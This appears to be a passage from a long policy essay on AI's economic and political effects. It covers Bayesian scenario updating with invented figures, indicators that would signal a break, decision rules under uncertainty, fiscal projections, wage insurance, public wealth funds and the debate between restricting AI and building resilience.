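We can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each scenario after a piece of news. We multiply each scenario's probability before the news by how likely the news would be if that scenario were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

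Suppose someone gives modest change a 50 percent chance, substantial change 30 percent and extreme change 20 percent. The year 2026 then brings ordinary growth and low unemployment. They think such a year had a probability of 0.95 under modest change, 0.90 under substantial change and 0.80 under extreme change. Multiplying each scenario's starting chance by its probability gives 0.475, 0.27 and 0.16, which add up to 0.905. Dividing each product by that total gives the first row of results below. The other two rows start again from 50, 30 and 20, and because of rounding they don't add up to exactly 100.

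| Evidence | Probability under each scenario | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A quiet 2026 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Growth above 4% in 2028 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.80 | 4% | 35% | 62% |
| Growth of 4% or less in 2028 | 0.98, 0.70, 0.20 | 66% | 28% | 5% |

An uneventful 2026 would barely change the probability of each scenario, because little happens that year even in the extreme one. Fast growth in 2028 would make extreme change the most likely scenario, while ordinary growth that year would cut its chance to about one in twenty.

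Evidence is weaker when something else could explain it. For example, America could grow by more than 4 percent because it is recovering from a recession. If that possibility raised the probability of such growth under modest change from 2 percent to 10 percent, then after seeing the growth, the probability of modest change would be 17 percent and that of extreme change 53 percent. People who write down these probabilities in advance will also find it harder to claim afterwards that every result fits their view.

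### Economic indicators

There is no agreement on which values would mark a break. The values below are judgements based on Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the United States, with the "substantial" scenario treated as a smooth transition.

| Indicator | Smooth transition | Economic break | When it could be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress with fixed staff and computing power | Steady or slowing | Keeps accelerating | 2027 onwards, if companies publish enough data |
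| Code changes that AI both writes and reviews | People check most of them | AI handles most, without more faults | 2027 onwards, if companies disclose it |
| AI's share of paid working time | Below 4.5% in mid-2028 | Above 6% in mid-2028 | 2028, if official surveys ask about hours |
| Unemployment in cognitive occupations | Below 5% | Above 8% while output grows fast | Monthly, most usefully from 2028 |
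| GDP growth | 2 to 5% a year | Above 7%, with no recession just before | Early 2029 for 2028 |
| Labour share of income | 56 to 60% | Below 52% | Around 2030, after revisions |

The signs inside AI companies should appear first, but they are the hardest for outsiders to see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes measuring how much code AI both writes and reviews. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she argues that this is more informative than the share of code AI writes, because a person who reviews every change can still be the bottleneck. She would also watch how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking forecasts of slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, or can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

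Combinations of indicators are more informative than any single one. Unemployment above 8 percent could come from an ordinary recession, and fast growth could come from building data centres. High unemployment among office workers during a boom would be much harder to explain without AI.

### Political indicators

The indicators below include events as well as quantities. Economic statistics are published every month, but political power often becomes visible only when someone tests it. South Koreans, for example, learned how their soldiers would respond to martial law on the night their president declared it.

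| Indicator | Power structure holds | Power structure breaks | When it could be read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over AI companies | A court or regulator stops a release or training run, and the company obeys | The company refuses and pays no price | The first serious conflict, perhaps 2027 |
| Dependence on one supplier | Ministries can replace their AI supplier within months | Replacing it would take years, and ministers give way to its demands | Now, if public auditors ask |
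| People needed to use force | Police and soldiers can stop an unlawful order by refusing it | One office can use force with a small staff | Yearly, from budgets and purchases |
| Source of government revenue | Taxes on employment stay near their present share | That share falls by a third or more and a few AI companies fill the gap | Yearly, probably in the 2030s |
| Secrecy about the best AI | Outside auditors test it within weeks | A company hides it for six months or more | Every quarter, if the law requires disclosure |
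| Elections and court rulings | Losing governments leave and officials obey judges | Rulers stay, and surveillance prevents effective protest | At each election or major ruling |

Some of these are warnings rather than proof of a break. A country could get most of its revenue from AI companies and remain a democracy, as Norway's experience with oil suggests. If its police also no longer needed most of their officers, the public would have lost two kinds of leverage over the government. If the government then ignored a court ruling, that would be strong evidence that the power structure had already changed.

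The same arithmetic works for events. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a political break is under way. They see a 5 percent chance that a company will defy a court order if the power structure is holding, and a 50 percent chance if it is breaking. Defiance would raise their estimate of a break from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Obedience would lower it only to about 6 percent, because even a company gaining power might obey a minor order. The most informative orders are therefore those that would hurt the company badly if it obeyed.

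Other political signs look similar in both scenarios. Protests may become rare because people are content or because the police identify organisers in advance. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the authorities question or detain people before a protest, and whether people say in anonymous surveys that they feel safe criticising the government. A state-run AI project would also be ambiguous, because it could put AI companies under democratic control or give a president a tool that nobody else can inspect. It would matter more whether Congress and the courts could examine the project than whether it existed. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicting AGI by 2027, expected a formal US project by 2027 or 2028. According to a two-year scorecard of the essays, that project has not started.

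Makrehchi proposes a broader test of whether institutions are keeping up. If audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and law and schools adapt within years, AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. If harm grows faster than oversight, or change overwhelms institutions within months, a break becomes more likely. He gives no thresholds, but governments could help set them by publishing how many serious AI incidents happen each year, what share an outside body discovers before the company reports them, and how long it takes to impose a binding remedy. A growing delay between discovery and remedy would be more worrying than a rising number of incidents, which could reflect better reporting.

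The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic could provide early evidence of whether the government still has power over AI companies. Handing over documents would show little, because companies routinely do that. If the commission found violations, ordered a costly change and later confirmed through its own tests that the companies had made it, that would be better evidence that the government still has this power. If the investigation ended without a public explanation while the government bought more of their AI, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the government had become too dependent on the companies to enforce the law.

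## What should be done while both remain possible?

Many of the indicators that could distinguish a smooth transition from a break will be hard to read before 2028, and some will stay unclear into the 2030s. Governments have to pass budgets and laws before then, and keeping current policy is also a choice. They can choose well without a correct forecast, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

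### Four ways to choose

A government could plan for the scenario it thinks most likely. It could instead choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, calculated by multiplying the policy's loss in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. Or it could try to limit its regret, which is the difference between its policy's loss in a scenario and the loss under the best policy for that scenario.

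Suppose the government can wait, prepare or restrict AI, and that a break would cost 8 percent of a year's GDP if it waited. Preparing would cost 0.2 percent of GDP and reduce that loss by 5 percentage points. Restricting AI would prevent the whole loss but give up benefits worth 2 percent of GDP in either scenario. These figures are invented to show how the rules differ.

| Policy | Loss in a smooth transition | Loss in a break | Expected loss if a break has a 10% chance | Largest regret |
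|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 8% | 0.8% | 6 points |
| Prepare | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 1.2 points |
| Restrict AI | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2 points |

A government that planned only for the most likely case, a smooth transition, would wait, because waiting causes no loss in that case. But it would be ignoring a 10 percent chance of a large loss. Minimizing expected loss and minimizing maximum regret both favour preparing. Expected loss, however, depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Minimizing maximum regret doesn't require a probability, but it can give far too much weight to remote dangers. If restricting AI cost only 1 percent, this rule would favour restriction even if the chance of a break were one in a million.

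Robust decision making, a method from RAND, starts with a policy instead of a forecast. Analysts run the policy through a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy to remove the worst failures and test it again. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends this approach because preparing for the one to three most likely futures is often futile in a fast-changing system. The resulting plan should do reasonably well in almost any future, partly because it can change as events unfold.

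For example, an analyst could vary the six inputs to Korinek and colleagues' model and find the combinations in which a fund for displaced workers runs out of money. But people still choose the range of assumptions and decide what counts as failure. The model also leaves out politics, and running it more times would not fix that.

### When does preparing pay?

In the example, preparing costs the United States about $60 billion and averts a loss of 5 percent of GDP if a break comes. On average, it pays if

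chance of a break × 5 > 0.2

Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a break is above 4 percent. Economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 percent, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average chance of 35 percent that AI would be at least as important as farming by 2040. Both numbers are far enough above 4 percent that someone who thinks a break unlikely could still want to prepare, although neither is the probability of a break.

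The threshold rises quickly if the preparation is less effective or more expensive:

| Change to the example | Preparing pays if the chance of a break is above |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| It averts only half of the 5 percent loss | 8% |
| It also does harm worth 1% of GDP if no break comes | 20% |
| It costs 0.2% of GDP every year for ten years | 40% |

The 20 percent threshold includes the cost of acting wrongly. If no break comes, the country pays for the preparation and also suffers its side effects, such as a rule that keeps useful software out of hospitals. The condition becomes

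chance of a break × 5 > 0.2 + chance of no break × 1

At 20 percent, both sides equal 1. The 40 percent threshold is based on a one-time loss. A break that cost 5 percent of GDP every year would justify much more spending.

It also matters whether a government can undo its mistake. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 2 percent of GDP a year, and after three years it becomes clear that no break was coming. If the government lifts the restriction then, the total cost is 6 percent of a year's GDP. If it lasts twenty years because the companies it protects defend it, the total is 40 percent. Inaction can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its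 long-term options open, rather than race towards advanced AI or try to slow it.

### Would growth pay for the response?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that rapid growth would bring a tax windfall large enough to help displaced workers on a scale "unimaginable today", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives reasons to expect less. It estimates how AI would change the American federal budget over thirty years in four scenarios if Congress kept current policies. Federal debt is now 101 percent of GDP, and official projections put it at 175 percent by 2056.

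| Scenario | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | None | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | Unemployment up 1 point, share of adults in the workforce down 1 point | The richest fifth | +16% | About 126% |
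| Capital wins | Unemployment up 2 points, share of adults in the workforce down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Debt still rises in every scenario, but more slowly, and even this improvement may be smaller than projected. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For instance, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. But Congress has kept much other spending roughly stable relative to GDP in the past, so it might well spend some of the gain.

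In the capital scenario, productivity growth rises by twice as much as in the other scenarios, yet debt is no lower than in the one where inequality rises. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 percent of capital owners' extra income, compared with the average rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth. If the government taxed that extra income at 25.9 percent, debt would fall to 81 percent of GDP, below its present level. The fiscal gain therefore depends as much on how the government taxes capital as on how fast the economy grows.

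In these scenarios, capital's gains take thirty years to add about as much to GDP as AI adds by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Congress could correct its mistakes several times in thirty years, but with only four, it would depend heavily on programmes already in place.

### Measures that help either way

Some preparations would be worth making even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, repairing the states' systems for paying unemployment insurance would help in the next recession, whatever its cause. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) points out that many of these systems still run on old software. During the pandemic, some took months to start emergency payments, and they made billions of dollars in improper payments.

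Better data would also improve later decisions. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies and a requirement that AI companies and firms using AI report how they use it and what happens to their workers. It also proposes a small government unit to track AI through the economy and warn when a policy should change. RAND's review by Sarma and colleagues recommends technical expertise, better testing of AI and continuous monitoring. These measures overlap with the audits and whistleblower protection that both camps already support. They cost little, but they only provide information, which someone must have the authority and will to use.

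Wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and then take one with lower pay, helps workers more directly. Until 2022, an American programme for workers displaced by trade paid those aged 50 or older half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Because payment starts only when a person takes a new job, it encourages people to return to work. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites an estimate that the programme raised the probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so a small trial makes more sense than an immediate national programme.

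Such a programme should cover everyone who loses a job for structural reasons. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be slow and often impossible, as the dispute over remote work and young people's jobs shows. Dynan and colleagues add that workers whose jobs moved abroad or disappeared for other reasons would have a fair complaint if only workers displaced by AI received help.

Retraining programmes tied to particular employers and industries have produced lasting gains, but general training often hasn't. Anthropic also suggests making it easier to enter licensed occupations, since about 24 percent of American workers have a licence or certificate. A bookkeeper who wants to become a dental hygienist would benefit from a shorter route whether she lost her job to software or an ordinary recession. But if AI replaced most work, these measures wouldn't be enough, because there would be too few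 jobs to train for.

### Policies that wait for a trigger

Larger transfers are harder to justify in advance. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take far less, about 9 percent of GDP. The universal payments would also shift support towards middle-income people unless the government kept its existing programmes for the poor. Congress has no good reason to spend this much while unemployment is near 4 percent, but it could agree now on what would happen if conditions changed.

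AI companies have proposed policies of this kind. Anthropic ties its suggestions to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and support rules that slow the replacement of workers. Those rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also calls for cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. OpenAI hasn't chosen the thresholds, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as early and exploratory.

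The choice of trigger could decide whether a policy ever takes effect. Unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which would set off Anthropic's second tier. In Dynan and colleagues' capital scenario, it rises only two points from today's level, to about 6 percent, because many people stop looking for work. All the gains could go to owners while unemployment stayed well below 10 percent. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, workforce participation and labour's share of income, but unemployment is its main trigger.

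The labour share would be a better trigger for taxing capital, but revisions can change it years later. Governments could use quick, imperfect signals for help that is easy to withdraw, and slower, more reliable ones for permanent changes. Three extra months of unemployment benefits mistakenly triggered by an ordinary recession would do little harm, but a permanent new tax system triggered the same way could last for decades. The triggers in the United States' Extended Benefits programme of 1970 were poorly designed. They have fired late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

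Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff might keep skilled workers employed through two bad years, but if demand for their work never returned, it would pay firms to maintain jobs with little purpose. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures if a permanent shift becomes clear, so that people's income depends less on having a job. Any law that creates such a credit should specify when or under what condition it ends.

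### Tax the owners or become one?

If labour's share of income fell sharply, governments would need to collect more from capital. They could raise existing taxes on profits, capital gains and inheritances. But higher rates discourage investment, and owners can move capital abroad unless countries act together. A consumption tax avoids some of these problems and can still reach fortunes made before the tax existed, when their owners spend them. The government could exempt a moderate amount of spending to protect people without large fortunes. However, an owner who kept the money in AI companies would pay little and keep the influence that comes with the shares.

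The main alternative to a tax is public ownership, either through a public wealth fund, which would give the government a share of the profits, or through individual accounts, which would give citizens a share directly. Dynan and colleagues argue that public ownership would survive changes of government better than a tax, since a narrow majority can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away a fund. Companies also have good reason to hide profits from the tax authorities but not from their shareholders.

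Such accounts need time to grow. If the government put $5,000 into each one and it earned 5 percent a year after inflation, the balance would be about $13,000 after twenty years. That could pay for retraining but could not replace a salary. Anthropic wants to start early for this reason and admits that the accounts can't compensate people for permanent job loss that happens soon. A public fund would also need time to grow, and if the government borrowed to buy shares, taxpayers would be left with the debt if AI companies' value collapsed. Much of the gain may also come before ordinary investors can buy in. Dynan and colleagues quote recent figures in which private firms held 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

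OpenAI also supports a public wealth fund, though Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticises the mechanisms as vague. The fund's design would greatly affect political power. If the fund voted its shares, ministers could direct AI companies without passing a law. If it didn't vote them, the government would still earn more when those companies grew, and might therefore regulate them less strictly. Small holdings spread across the whole economy, run by managers whom ministers can't dismiss, would reduce both dangers. Individual accounts would reduce them further, but people with little money might sell their shares early and lose the benefit.

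AI Frontiers treats the smooth transition and the break as successive phases and proposes wage insurance now, tax reform next, and public ownership and basic services later. This order is practical because a payment system built for laid-off workers can later pay dividends to everyone. But the plan assumes that the phases arrive in order and that governments remain free to act in each one, and a political break would take away that freedom.

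### When one scenario's cure is the other's disease

Tight restrictions on AI and rapid deregulation are both much riskier than collecting data or offering wage insurance. If the transition is smooth, restrictions would delay useful products and protect the largest developers from competition. If AI instead breaks economic or political structures, restrictions might provide time that would not be available later. Rapid deregulation would spread useful AI sooner in a smooth transition, but if a break followed, the government would have lost inspectors and reporting rules shortly before it needed them, and rebuilding an agency takes years.

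Scenario planners test such policies by imagining how they would work in very different futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers five scenarios, each with two endings, for testing their plans. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI improves quickly or gradually and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones control it. The centre doesn't claim that any of them will happen.

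In "Plateau", AI progress stalls. In one ending, investors lose money, but cheap open models help people adapt at their own pace. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads to open models, and hackers remove the models' safeguards. Criminals then attack shops, delivery companies and town governments, and the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of the largest models. An earlier government ban on open models would have prevented much of this damage.

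In another of the centre's scenarios, "Big AI", restrictions on open models help a few companies take over the market, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. So the same ban that would be useful protection in one future would contribute to a political break in another. A more robust policy would keep open models legal, strengthen defences at hospitals and councils first, and delay a model's release only when tests find a specific danger. This policy would be imperfect in both futures, but less likely to make either much worse.

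The scenarios can also help planners prepare for more than one future. In "Plateau", progress slows sharply by late 2026, but AI has kept improving, so a government that had prepared only for that scenario would now have to start again. Axios quotes the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory as saying that scenarios are useful for planning because they are "not predetermined", so people can still influence which one happens.

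Officials can practise the decisions as well. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour exercises with policymakers, researchers and company leaders, based on nine AGI crises. In an exercise, officials can discover before a real emergency that two agencies each expect the other to shut down a dangerous system, though an exercise can't prove that a policy works.

### Restriction or resilience?

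Derek Thompson, who accepts the normal technology view of jobs but not of AI's dangers, argued for restrictions in May 2026. He pointed out that cars changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets or viruses, whereas self-improving AI might develop frightening abilities very quickly. He concluded that AI is an abnormal technology, and that such a technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling dangerous products. He didn't specify which products or who would decide.

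Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A presidential order banning open models because criminals might misuse them would have all three. They object much less to government testing before release, if companies agree to it, because it could give defenders time to prepare.

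Kapoor and Narayanan think strict control would be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such physical obstacle, they argue, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers could travel. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

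Their historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The American government once restricted its export, proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The episode is good evidence that governments can underestimate the benefits of a technology they fear, but not that every such technology is safe, since encryption could not plan an attack by itself.

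Instead, Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Programs that find software flaws much faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair flaws before criminals could exploit them. Governments could pay experts to do the same for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they could check orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and hire specialists to look for gaps. These defences would work whether or not an attacker used AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also treats resilience as a central part of competing with other countries, not only as protection against accidents.

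Resilience works well against ordinary cybercrime, because a hospital can restore its records after an attack and repair the flaw. It works less well against a pandemic, because a single failure could kill millions of people before society recovered. It also does little about a company or president with exclusive control of the best AI, since better passwords and DNA checks don't limit what the owner can do. Thompson's case is strongest for the last two dangers, though he still has to show that a particular restriction would reduce them.

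Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can order a restriction. But a government that can't organise better defences may also be unable to run a fair licensing system. If restriction were the only defence, a cheaper way to train AI could suddenly remove it, and Narayanan warns in *AI Normal Technology* that shocks would then come more abruptly. Restricting a model does much more good if hospitals and software makers use the time gained to repair their systems.

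### The dangers of waiting and of acting

Governments that wait can design a policy for the problem they actually have. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that American policymakers discussed much of the damage from Chinese imports only after it was deeply entrenched. Employment in the affected towns generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs there. Few of those jobs went to the workers who had lost theirs.

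The value of waiting depends on whether the government could still act later. Suppose again that preparing costs 0.2 percent of GDP and averts a loss of 5 percent, and that a break has a 10 percent chance. A government that waits for proof pays the 0.2 percent only if a break comes. If it is certain that it could still respond in time, waiting is cheaper. If there is an even chance that it will be too late, the expected loss from waiting is 0.10 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.26 percent of GDP, which is more than the 0.2 percent cost of preparing now. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of responding in time is above about 63 percent.

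A political break could push that chance close to zero. If AI's owners had become rich enough to block a new tax, or a ruler no longer needed citizens' cooperation, the public could understand the problem and still be unable to fix it. Waiting is therefore much more reasonable when setting the size of a wage subsidy than when deciding who controls the police or how to keep courts independent. Parliaments can already require that humans command police units and that ministries be able to switch AI suppliers. Those rules would be a fairly small burden in a smooth transition, and they would protect the power to make other decisions later.

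But early action can also cause the break it is meant to prevent. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The government presented it as a defence against communist violence, but the Nazis used it to arrest their opponents, and it stayed in force until 1945. An AI emergency agency with the power to enter any data centre, take over any model and forbid rivals to build their own could give a president exclusive use of the strongest systems. The American government has already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a worrying example of control over an AI company.

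A government can reduce this danger by separating the power to stop an AI system from the power to use it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, proposes authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and that need not include authority to run the blocked model. Courts should be able to review each order quickly, and outside experts should see the evidence. An expiry date helps only if the person who holds the power can't extend it alone. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades, because American law lets the president renew an emergency each year without a vote in Congress. Emergency powers over AI would be safer if they ended after a few months unless the legislature voted to continue them.
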